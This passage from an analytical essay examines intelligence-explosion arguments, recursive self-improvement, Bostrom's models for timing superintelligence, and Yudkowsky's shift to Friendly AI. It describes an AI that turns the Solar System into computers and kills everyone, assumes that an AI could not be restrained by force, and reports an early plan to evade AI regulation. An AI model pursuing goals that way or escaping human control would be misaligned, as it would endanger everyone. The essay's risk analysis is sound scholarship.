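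The example assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of research. Suppose instead that each one needs r times as much as the one before. The AI's speed doubles with each step, so step n takes T(r/2)ⁿ, counting the first design as step 0. If r is less than 2, the steps still get shorter and the total time is 2T/(2 − r).

| r | Length of the first three steps | Total time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
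| 1 | T, 0.5T, 0.25T | 2T | Infinite speed at a finite date |
| 1.5 | T, 0.75T, 0.56T | 4T | Infinite speed at a finite date |
| 1.9 | T, 0.95T, 0.90T | 20T | Infinite speed at a finite date |
| 2 | T, T, T | No limit | Exponential growth |
| 3 | T, 1.5T, 2.25T | No limit | Growth slower than exponential |

The explosion can therefore still happen if research gets harder with every step, as long as the factor r by which it gets harder is less than 2. The date is very sensitive to r. If the first step takes two years, the limit is eight years away for r = 1.5 and forty years away for r = 1.9. When r is above 2, the machine keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. At r = 4, its speed grows only linearly.

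The calculation also includes only thinking time. If a factory needs six months to make each processor, no doubling can take less than six months, however fast the AI thinks. Speed then grows exponentially at best, even with r = 1, and does not become infinite on any date. An experiment with a fixed length has the same effect. So people who disagree about whether an explosion will happen usually disagree about the size of r, or about how much of the work faster thinking can shorten.

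### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad believes the argument fails because no one has given good reason to expect machines to keep improving themselves fast enough, for long enough, to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence.

Thorstad's main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back, so the easy catches soon run out. In the 1950s the US Food and Drug Administration approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, and by the 2000s it approved fewer than one. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies put in far more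 labour and capital. Thorstad adds that machine researchers would also find new ideas harder to come by as the easy ones were used up.

The semiconductor figures weaken the argument less than they seem to. At one doubling every two years, the period contains about 21 doublings, so an eighteenfold rise in effort means that each doubling needed about 14 per cent more research than the last. In the processor example this gives an r of about 1.14, far below 2. Moore's law did not lead to an explosion because human researchers do not think twice as fast when chip speeds double. If AI did all the research and its output kept pace with its hardware, the same rate of diminishing returns would allow an explosion. This assumes that nothing besides research slows the work, and chips are only one field. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the think tank FAI, reports a similar reply by the researchers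 Erdil and Besiroglu, who accept diminishing returns but argue that explosive growth is still possible if returns diminish slowly enough.

The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If programmers can speed up nine-tenths of a computation without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad applies this to mines, power supplies and chip factories, which nobody can make thousands of times more efficient overnight. He also points to physical limits, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These are good reasons to doubt an explosion within days or months, but they matter less to Chalmers, who allows decades. Thorstad calculates that intelligence that doubled every two years would grow about a thousandfold in twenty years. If that growth lasted, it would be enough for Chalmers's conclusion, even without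 any acceleration.

Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings, weather forecasting and protein folding. If intelligence had grown in line with the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022. This objection depends partly on how performance is measured. On the Elo scale for chess, a fixed gap in points corresponds to a fixed ratio between the players' expected scores, so a linear rise in points is exponential when measured by that ratio. Chalmers had warned that the proportionality thesis can hold on one measure of intelligence and fail on another. Thorstad asked his opponents for a plausible measure that grows exponentially and said that nobody had supplied one. They can now point to the length of the tasks that AI systems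 complete, though completing longer tasks is not the same as being more intelligent.

Thorstad makes two points against Chalmers that seem right. Turing is a single case from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so his example cannot show that returns will hold up through many rounds of improvement. Turing was also a better designer than many people who were at least as intelligent, which suggests that intelligence and design ability do not rise together. Thorstad says that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and neither Good nor Chalmers offers much evidence about rates of growth. He does not claim that a singularity is physically impossible.

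### Evidence from AI research

When Chalmers wrote, nobody could measure whether AI was speeding up AI research, but that has begun to change. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about recursive self-improvement, reports Anthropic's statement that its model Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the preview release of its programming tool Claude Code. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, reports that the tasks the best systems could do, measured by how long they take a person, grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and about 12 hours so far in 2026.

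These task lengths grew roughly eightfold, tenfold and ninefold in successive full years. This is extremely fast, but the pace was nearly constant, so it looks like exponential growth rather than the ever shorter doublings in Worley's example. The figures also don't isolate the effect of AI on its own development. Over the same years companies hired more researchers and used far more computing power, and both can produce progress without a feedback loop.

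People also disagree about what kind of feedback counts as "recursive self-improvement". According to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, some people use the term for any contribution of AI to better AI. Others reserve it for growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves without human help. Recursive self-improvement has clearly begun under the first definition, but that is very little evidence about whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

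Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term and ask when there would be "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress speeds up with no growth in the number of researchers or the supply of computers. They measure this using elasticities, each of which is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms faster, so they multiply the elasticities along this loop. They then add the direct effect of existing discoveries on new ones, which can help or hinder. If the total is above one, progress accelerates. If it is exactly one, growth is exponential, as it is when r = 2 in the processor example. If it is below one, growth gradually slows.

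To estimate where AI research stands, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange this condition into a product of three numbers, which must also exceed one:

- **The return to research.** They assume that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms both triple each year, which makes this number about 1.
- **The response of capabilities to better algorithms.** They take this to be about 6.5, with capabilities measured on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from benchmark results.
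- **The response of research to more capable AI.** This is the hardest to measure, so they work out how large it would have to be.

For acceleration to sustain itself, a one-point rise on Epoch's index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Based on engineers' reports, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain since coding agents arrived is about 9 per cent. The product of the three numbers is then about 0.6, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration. They add that the gain per point has been rising lately and that their model does not rule out an acceleration in the near future.

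This estimate depends on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, from 2.5-fold for the first stage of training at the largest scale to tenfold for the whole process. If nothing else changes, a tenfold gain lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate, while a 2.5-fold gain raises it to about 18 per cent. Reports from engineers also vary widely. Technical workers in a METR survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while the figure in Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model was about four times. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024, but that does not mean research sped up by the same factor. Two of the researchers, writing for METR, called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a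 long and rapid acceleration.

Experiments may be the main bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing power for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. If researchers need a fixed amount of computing power to test each idea, cleverer ideas will not help for long. An attempt to measure how far labour can replace experimental computing was inconclusive. AI might also improve only some of the algorithms that go into a model, producing what the paper calls a "growth spurt" that ends when the remaining algorithms limit further progress.

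Cunningham and colleagues also revive Chalmers's worry that abilities may not rise together. They distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind, so AI could become very good at optimising AI while its effect on the economy hardly accelerated. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

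Basil Halperin, one of Cunningham's co-authors, also worked on *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson et al., 2026). Its model includes the money that AI earns and that companies spend on further research. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the research in other fields, and a singularity follows within six years. The simulation starts from full automation of software research, which nobody has yet achieved.

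Observers might not notice when AI research crosses the threshold for an intelligence explosion. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares the gain that passes from one generation of AI to the next with the rate at which research gets harder. The ratio of the two works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. Small improvements lead to larger ones if the ratio is above one, and their effects die out if it is below one. When the ratio is just above one, growth is so slow at first that it looks like ordinary progress, while a company with enough money and computers can advance quickly with a ratio below one. By this reasoning, neither the steep rise in task lengths nor its steady pace shows whether an explosion has started. Burtsev also finds that the time needed to develop each new model limits the speed of the loop, as the factory did in the processor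 example. Laboratories that learn from one another can cross the threshold together even if none would alone.

### Kurzweil's law and the forecast dates

Ray Kurzweil bases his argument for a singularity more on the history of technology than on self-improving machines. He argues that technology grows exponentially, a pattern he calls the law of accelerating returns. When one kind of hardware reaches its limits, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He therefore expects computing to keep improving after Moore's law ends, and he extrapolates the trend to predict human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

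Worley begins his FAQ with a rougher version of this argument. He argues that language took millions of years to develop, the printing press a few more millennia, the computer a few centuries and the Internet a couple of decades, so progress will eventually take "essentially no time at all". This is weak evidence, because whoever makes such a list chooses the milestones, and people remember recent inventions in more detail than ancient ones.

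Gordon Moore, for whom Moore's law is named, was sceptical about the singularity. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, whom Chalmers cites, doubted that hardware trends can show when AI will arrive, and distrusted forecasts on the scale of decades. A growth trend can also fit past data well and then change. Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model in which the world's population, if it kept growing as it had, would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

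The movement's own forecasts, and those it took from Good and Vinge, can now be compared with what happened. Chalmers collected several of these forecasts, and his own is in the last row.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | Missed |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
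| Yudkowsky | 1996 | Singularity by 2021 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, *The Plan to Singularity* | 1999 | 2010 | Missed |
| Worley | Early 2000s | Singularity by about 2030, at the earliest between 2005 and 2010 | Earliest dates missed, 2030 open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI in 2029, singularity in 2045 | Open |
| Chalmers | 2010 | Human-level AI probably before 2100, but not before about 2040 | Open |

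Every forecast whose date has passed was too early. This counts against the forecasters' methods more than against Good's argument, which implies no date. Yudkowsky based his 1996 estimate on hardware trends and later withdrew it. Chalmers thought such estimates went wrong because software was the real bottleneck, and wrote in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He was only partly right to play down hardware. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that progress in algorithms has depended on that growth.

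The open forecasts predict different things. Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 requires only a machine of human ability, and people may disagree about whether one exists. Vinge's forecast for 2030 requires a mind greater than ours. In his FAQ, Worley argued that if people couldn't write such a mind themselves, computers should be fast enough by 2040 at the latest to find one by brute force, trying programs until one worked.

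## The argument over hastening or delaying superintelligence

The early singularitarians wanted superintelligence soon, partly because they thought speed was the safe choice. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky argued that AI had to arrive by about 2010, and preferably by 2005, so that it came before more destructive technologies, above all nanotechnology. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," he wrote. He no longer favours haste, but some of his reasons for it still come up in arguments against pausing AI.

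### Solidarity and the case for haste

Yudkowsky based Solidarity, his principle that speed gives humanity its best chance of survival, on four steps:

1. If humanity lasts long enough, someone will create a greater-than-human intelligence, whatever safeguards exist.
2. Someone may create a superweapon first, most likely through nanotechnology.
3. People therefore cannot avoid the issue, and can only choose which of the two comes first.
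4. Superintelligence is the better choice, because an intelligence can have a conscience.

He added that delay would condemn many people now living to die of old age. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to stay alive until Apotheosis. He also thought that anyone who wanted a long delay would have to use coercion, which would drive the key technologies into secret projects, probably run by rogue states or terrorists.

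Yudkowsky supported the first step by appealing to very long timescales. He thought someone would build an AI or enhance a brain within a thousand years or so, that evolution would produce superintelligence within a million years, and that in a few hundred billion years the universe would become unliveable unless intelligent beings intervened. None of this is a reason to hurry, because a person can be certain that superintelligence will exist by the year 3000 and still prefer that it arrive in 2100 rather than 2010.

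He also argued from the absence of alien visitors. If a species could go on forever with minds like ours, he reasoned, some earlier one would have spread through the universe and reached Earth, so he concluded that "something mysterious happens, and it happens to everyone". But that would include any species that hurried, and Yudkowsky admitted that he could think of no outcome, from complete success to a complete fizzle, that would explain the absence. It is therefore no evidence for hastening superintelligence.

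The race with nanotechnology did give a reason to hurry, but it turned out not to be close. Yudkowsky warned in 1999 that people could not count on delaying until 2020. That year passed without a nanotechnological war, and nobody has built the weapons he feared. He had allowed that both technologies might develop more slowly. Other weapons, such as engineered diseases, could replace nanotechnology in his argument, but AI might help people make them, in which case hurrying AI would bring those weapons closer.

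The step about conscience is the weakest, because the fact that an intelligence can have a conscience shows only that a good outcome is possible. Yudkowsky wrote that we can rely on a superintelligence not to be "blindly destructive", but one that cared nothing for people could destroy them knowingly, as he accepted elsewhere in the *Principles*. The owners of weapons may also have a conscience, or at least fear retaliation, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. To justify haste, Yudkowsky needed to show that humanity was more likely to survive a superintelligence built in a hurry than to survive its own weapons while building one carefully, but he did not estimate either probability.

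He also asked what the point of delay would be, since a later generation would face the same options. That generation might have better odds, though, if researchers had learned by then how to make a superintelligence safe. Yudkowsky had less reason to expect this at the time, because he still thought a superintelligence would probably be ethical without anyone's help. If that is true, safety research achieves little and delay only means that more people die. Much of the disagreement about haste is about whether a superintelligence would be ethical by default.

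Some singularitarians still call for urgency, but in making superintelligence safe rather than in building it sooner. In Transpolitica's *The question of urgency*, David Wood repeats that there is "no time to lose" in adopting safety principles. He thinks AGI could arrive as early as 2030, and that it may take years to win over the powerful interests that stand in the way.

### Nonsuppression and the case against bans

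Yudkowsky gave four reasons for opposing bans, even on nanotechnology. The first, a practical one, was that if the industrial democracies slowed or banned nanotechnology, rogue states or terrorists would develop it instead. He compared this to the Second World War, when refusing to develop nuclear weapons could have handed victory to Hitler. He thought it was suicide to suppress the development of such weapons, but not to suppress their spread.

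That distinction is hard to apply to AI, because anyone who obtains a finished program can easily copy it. The practical argument is also awkward because the singularitarians themselves were among the people likely to carry on the work elsewhere. In his *Plan*, Yudkowsky wrote that they should be ready to oppose attempts to regulate AI and to evade the rules if opposition failed. He mentioned Australia and, "if necessary, China" as places where the project could move. This supports his claim that bans displace work, but the claim is a poor excuse for people who would move the work themselves.

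His second reason was unity. For everyone who loves one technology and expects another to destroy the world, there is probably someone who thinks the reverse. Yudkowsky had seen people argue that nanotechnology was the key to the future while AI would exterminate humanity. He described the two sides as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both do worse if each pursues its own advantage. If they spent their time sabotaging each other, he argued, less far-sighted organisations would end up in charge.

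A truce between such groups suits them both, but it exposes the rest of humanity to both risks, a drawback he did not consider. If each technology has an independent 10 per cent chance of destroying the world and both groups go ahead, the combined chance of destruction is 19 per cent.

Yudkowsky also feared that bans would spread. He predicted that a "Nanotechnology Safety Act" would lead to a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill" covering AI and brain–computer interfaces too, and he compared campaigning for such a law to dropping a match in a fireworks factory. Public alarm can spread this way, but lawmakers can also keep a ban narrow. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons left medical research legal.

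His last reason was ethical. He thought that beings with evolved emotions could not trust themselves to decide which technologies to suppress, and he asked how he could know that AI hardware would not depend on nanotechnology research. He compared suppressing technologies to "trying to steer a car by shooting out the tires". Developers should show the same humility, since people who cannot tell which technologies are safe to stop can hardly be sure which are safe to build. Building a dangerous technology could also cause extinction, which is irreversible, whereas governments can lift a mistaken ban.

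People who favour a ban answer the practical argument by proposing an international ban in which countries check on one another. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, described how one side in an earlier disarmament cut its weapons in half with a huge circular saw so that the other side's spy planes could see they had been destroyed. An algorithm can't be visibly destroyed in this way, but a large data centre is hard to hide. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, suggests that the United States and China could agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors confirming that their biggest AI centres are idle.

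Bostrom is much more doubtful about a complete international ban. He thinks a global ban with effective verification could avoid one problem with a ban in a single country, which might exempt national security and so push AI work into the military. But a global ban might never end, because development would not be continuing in any other country, and he worries that the body enforcing it could grow into a global totalitarian system. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the ban, lifting it could also set off a sudden jump in AI that would be riskier than steady progress. In the worst case, people would eventually be able to run dangerous systems on ordinary consumer hardware, which inspectors could not monitor.

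He prefers a pause by the leading developer, which could use its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new enforcement agency and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. However, he estimates that the current lead is only a few months.

Nonsuppression is a useful warning about these serious dangers. It does not justify a general rule against bans, because how likely the dangers are depends on how a ban works and how much visible equipment the banned research needs.

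### What a year's delay costs

Yudkowsky's argument about old age can be put into numbers using the *Principles*' figure of 150,000 deaths a day. At that rate, a year's delay means about 55 million more deaths, or about 0.67 per cent of the 8.2 billion people now alive. The delay would therefore save more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowered the chance that superintelligence kills everyone by more than about 0.67 percentage points.

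The break-even point is a little lower when the danger is high, because some of the people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. Let p be the chance of extinction without the delay, N the number of people alive and D the number who die while waiting. The two choices save equally many people when the delay lowers the chance of extinction by

(1 − p) × D / (N − D).

| Chance of extinction without delay | Fall needed to justify a year's delay | Share of the risk that this removes |
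|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.67 points | 67% |
| 5% | 0.64 points | 13% |
| 20% | 0.54 points | 2.7% |
| 50% | 0.34 points | 0.7% |

Someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent should accept a year's delay if it removes at least a thirty-seventh of that risk, while someone who puts it at 1 per cent should accept the delay only if it removes at least two-thirds. Below about 0.7 per cent, no delay is justified. People who agree on the value of every life can therefore still disagree about a pause because they estimate the risk differently.

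The calculation assumes that a successful superintelligence would end death. If it would save only half the people who now die each year, each year of delay would lose about 27 million lives. The calculation also counts every life equally, so a ninety-year-old's death during the delay matters as much as a child's death in a catastrophe. That is reasonable if both would otherwise have lived indefinitely. If superintelligence would add only a few years to each life, delay does much less harm, because most people who die in any given year are old and have the fewest years to lose.

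It also leaves out everyone who has not been born yet, and it assumes that nothing else changes during the year. Any extra danger from other technologies, such as the nanotechnological war that Yudkowsky expected, reduces the benefit of waiting.

### Counting future people

If future people count as much as present ones, the deaths during a delay become almost irrelevant. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) opens with what looks like an extreme case for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars. By one estimate, an advanced civilisation could get 10⁴² computing operations per second from each star, and a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could therefore support about 10³⁸ simulated human lives each century, so each second of delay in colonising it loses about 10²⁹ potential lives. Even if only biological people count, with ten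 billion around each star, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost per second.

Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should still put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so it would waste only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. He calculated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. He defined an existential risk as one that could destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential.

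If the future lasts a billion years, one per cent of it is ten million years. A one-year delay then breaks even if it lowers the risk by one ten-millionth of a percentage point, a reduction nearly seven million times smaller than the one needed when only present people count. Giving each future life a thousandth of the weight of a present one would make almost no difference, because there could be so many future lives.

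Much smaller numbers lead to a similar conclusion. Suppose a person cares about only ten future people for each person now alive, and a year's delay does not harm those future people. Extinction would then destroy about 90 billion lives that matter to her, and a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.06 percentage points.

Bostrom argues that utilitarians should minimise total risk, which does not always mean delaying superintelligence. If nanotechnology had been about to destroy the world in 2010, building AI as fast as possible might have been the safest course, and *Astronomical Waste* would have supported the young Yudkowsky. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the dangers of waiting with those of launching AGI. Each year of waiting carries some risk of another catastrophe, but it also allows safety work that improves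 people's chance of surviving the launch. They should stop waiting when another year of safety work would raise their overall chance of survival by less than that year's other dangers would lower it.

Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that selfish developers who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles. Spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the overall danger, because a developer who obtains a safer method might launch sooner.

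The argument also depends on what counts as a valuable future. Someone who thinks the machines replacing humanity would lead good lives can accept every number in *Astronomical Waste* and still not think human extinction would mean losing a valuable future. For most other people who give future generations full weight, safety comes first unless waiting brings greater dangers from other sources.

### Bostrom's model for people now alive

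In 2003 Bostrom had already noticed that the answer changes if only the interests of actual people count. On this "person-affecting" view, extinction is bad because it harms the people who die, and the absence of later generations is not a further loss. People alive now may have some chance of living for billions of years, but only if humanity survives and they live long enough to benefit from the necessary breakthroughs. Bostrom wrote that a person-affecting utilitarian should therefore stress the speed of technological development and weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe. He thought it unjustified to put the chance of those breakthroughs happening within our lifetimes below about 1 per cent.

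In his 2026 paper, Bostrom works out this balance for superintelligence. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to have a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for little gain. About 170,000 people die each day, and everyone now alive will die within decades if nothing changes.

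His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy twenty-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

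(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent. The 97 per cent figure is striking, but it says little about policy, because people can also launch later.

Bostrom therefore adds time. People die at a constant yearly rate m₀ before the launch and at a much lower rate m₁ after a successful one. The risk starts at p₀ and falls continuously at a rate r as safety work advances. The best delay is

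t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or no delay if this comes out at zero or less. Put more simply, people should wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r) and then launch. With his values for the two death rates, 2.5 per cent and 0.07 per cent, the formula gives these delays:

| Starting risk | Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
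| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense when the danger from superintelligence is large and safety research keeps reducing it at a moderate pace. Waiting is nearly useless when that research is slow, unless the starting risk is very high, and a long wait is unnecessary when the research is very fast.

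The delays the model recommends are too short, however, because it assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. That rate gives the right average remaining lifespan of 40 years, but it spreads deaths evenly over people's lives, when most occur in old age. At that rate, 22 per cent of the people now alive die within ten years. At 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.76 per cent die in a year, or roughly 7 per cent in ten years. With this lower rate in the formula, a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies a delay of about eleven years instead of eight months. The true answer is somewhat shorter, because the death rate rises as the people now alive grow older. Even on Bostrom's moral assumption, then, moderate delays look better than his basic model suggests.

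In his more elaborate models, the best time to wait depends on the assumptions. People who value the near future more than the distant future should usually wait longer, since they care less about the extra centuries. So should people who dislike gambling with their lives, such as anyone who would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and immediate death. If superintelligence would make life much better as well as longer, people should wait less. A treatment for ageing that did not depend on superintelligence would be a reason to wait longer. If people were confident that such a treatment was about to slow age-related decline by 90 per cent, Bostrom thinks they might do well to wait 50 years, because most of them could still expect to be alive then.

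The timing of a pause also matters. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess how well their methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it for safety work, so Bostrom expects safety research to progress very quickly for weeks or months and then slow down. He therefore recommends moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, typically for months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This would work only if developers could recognise AGI when they reached it and were still willing to stop, with competitors perhaps a few months behind. He also says decisions should depend on safety test results, not on a date fixed in advance.

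### Replies to Bostrom

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was shocked that Bostrom, a leading theorist of existential risk, would write such a paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today and leaves future generations to later work, which a misaligned superintelligence might prevent anyone from writing. He also thinks Bostrom misjudges what people want. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

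Häggström's title is unfair to Bostrom's paper, which recommends slowing down at the critical stage. Bostrom also says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But Häggström has a good point about consent, which Bostrom does not discuss. A patient agrees to her own operation, whereas a developer who launches superintelligence makes that choice for eight billion people, many of them young and healthy, and most of whom have never been asked. Häggström wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He does not require unanimity, which would amount to a ban.

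He had earlier also distrusted Bostrom's arithmetic as a guide to policy when it favoured safety. In a 2016 book he worried that politicians might take literally Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives.

Readers on LessWrong argued mainly about the moral premise of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One critic complained that the premise settles the answer in advance, because if humanity should gamble almost anything on immortality for the present generation, and only AI can provide it, then humanity should gamble on AI. To test the premise, he imagined that everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. He was confident that almost any elected politician would call this a catastrophe, whereas the premise, taken strictly, implies that it would be no great loss.

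Bostrom replied that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally, and that philosophers often work out what follows from a view without endorsing it. Another commenter cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the most straightforward way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring about them at all. He is right, and the difference matters a great deal, because caring about even ten future people per living person cuts the break-even point by a factor of eleven.

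A person-affecting view can take account of this concern without giving merely possible people claims of their own. Many living people want their grandchildren to have children, or want humanity to continue, and extinction would defeat those wishes. Bostrom discusses people's concern for one another only among those alive today, and he suggests that it roughly cancels out because the young also care about the old. That reply doesn't work for the wish that humanity continue, because no similar wish weighs against it.

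### The moral assumptions that decide the matter

The most important assumption is how much moral weight to give people who do not yet exist. If they get even modest weight, a small improvement in safety justifies a year's delay. If they count as much as people alive today, an almost immeasurably small improvement is enough. Only someone who gives them little or no weight can treat deaths during the delay as the main consideration.

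For someone who sets future people aside, the choice between hastening and delaying superintelligence depends heavily on the value of a very long life. Bostrom considers the view that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more years. He rejects it because old age now brings illness and loneliness that a successful superintelligence might remove. People who accept that view should want a longer delay, since haste would risk the lives of the young for extra years of little value.

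People alive today also have conflicting interests. A healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.07 per cent chance of dying within a year, and so should accept a year's delay if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points. Someone in their early eighties, with about a 5 per cent chance of dying, would need a reduction of nearly 5 points. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch, and that a policy that gives priority to the worst off should therefore move faster.

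All these calculations treat a death from old age and a death caused by superintelligence as equally bad. Many people would disagree, because they think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them, or that nobody may risk another person's life without permission. For them, 55 million deaths a year are a strong reason to fund research on ageing but do not entitle a company to risk everyone's life.

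## How the movement turned from speed to safety

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 to build a superintelligence soon, and its successor now campaigns to stop anyone from building one. He changed his mind in stages. By 2001 he believed that programmers would have to design an AI's benevolence, but he expected the extra work to take little time. He first called for a worldwide halt in 2023.

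### The original plan

Two donors, Brian and Sabine Atkins, paid for the institute's start. In his *Plan*, Yudkowsky had first imagined that volunteers around the world would write the core of an AI together, as programmers had done with Linux, and that companies would help improve it because it could find errors in their software. The institute would begin with one or two programmers and grow to a couple of dozen people once it had a major sponsor. By April 2001 he thought a private team could probably do the work without the volunteers or companies.

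The result would be a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself. Yudkowsky expected it to improve until it could "decide what to do next". Leaving that decision to the machine made sense only if a sufficiently intelligent machine would decide well.

### Why intelligence stopped being enough

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) explained why he had once been willing to rely on this. He had hoped for an "objective morality", meaning moral statements that anyone could prove as facts without first accepting another moral statement. If such statements exist, a superintelligence could discover them as it discovers theorems, and its makers would not need to teach it right from wrong. Yudkowsky did not claim to know that they exist, but for at least one or two years he relied entirely on the chance that they do, because he could find no other basis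 for preferring one outcome to another.

He gave up this position when he noticed that even an objective morality might need some starting material. A machine with no preferences might think forever without finding a reason to act. He wrote that people would like "a Meaning of Life that can be explained to a rock", and that there may not be one. He then came to accept that objective morality might be impossible, and that some outcomes would still be better than others even if it was. Programmers would have to give the AI its first values whether or not objective morality was possible, so they could start work without settling the question.

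Yudkowsky thought that selfishness and the wish to dominate had evolved in humans, and that a machine would have no such drives unless its makers put them there. So he didn't expect an AI to be hostile by nature, and he blamed films for the idea that AIs would rebel as oppressed people do.

These texts date the first change fairly closely. In April 2001, Yudkowsky described the central conclusion about morality in *Creating Friendly AI* as recent, and the work came out on 15 June. He also revised the *Principles* that April, and there he still thought a superintelligence would probably be super-ethical. So he had stopped relying on automatic benevolence while still expecting it. He later rejected everything he had dated 2002 or earlier, which suggests that he became much more pessimistic after that. In autobiographical posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008, he called his early plan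 a mistake that could have destroyed the world if he had been able to carry it out.

### What "Creating Friendly AI" proposed

Yudkowsky used "Friendly" for an AI whose actions benefit people and do not harm them, whatever happens inside it. He ruled out any design that depended on the AI being stupid or misinformed, because it would fail as the AI improved itself. He also assumed that nobody could restrain the AI by force. This made him impatient with unbreakable commandments like those Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots, since he argued that if an AI no longer wants to be Friendly, its makers have already lost.

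He wanted an AI that could correct its own goals. It would treat what its programmers told it as evidence about the right goal, not as the goal itself. He imagined a planet whose politicians fight over which side of the road to drive on, although both parties ultimately want fewer accidents. A Friendly traffic controller would send cars to whichever side is safer, even if its programmers had guessed wrong. The AI would also know that fallible people had written its first goals, and it would look for errors they had introduced. It would check its principles against one another, so that no principle could justify itself.

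Sceptics offered the example of an AI that is asked to solve a famous mathematical problem and turns the Solar System into computers to do it, killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that everybody who hears the story recognises this as unfriendly, and that an AI which fully understood how people make such judgements might not need any design compromises. But an AI could understand a judgement without caring about it, just as a swindler can understand honesty. Yudkowsky's design therefore depended on the programmers correctly giving the AI an initial wish to adopt human moral judgement.

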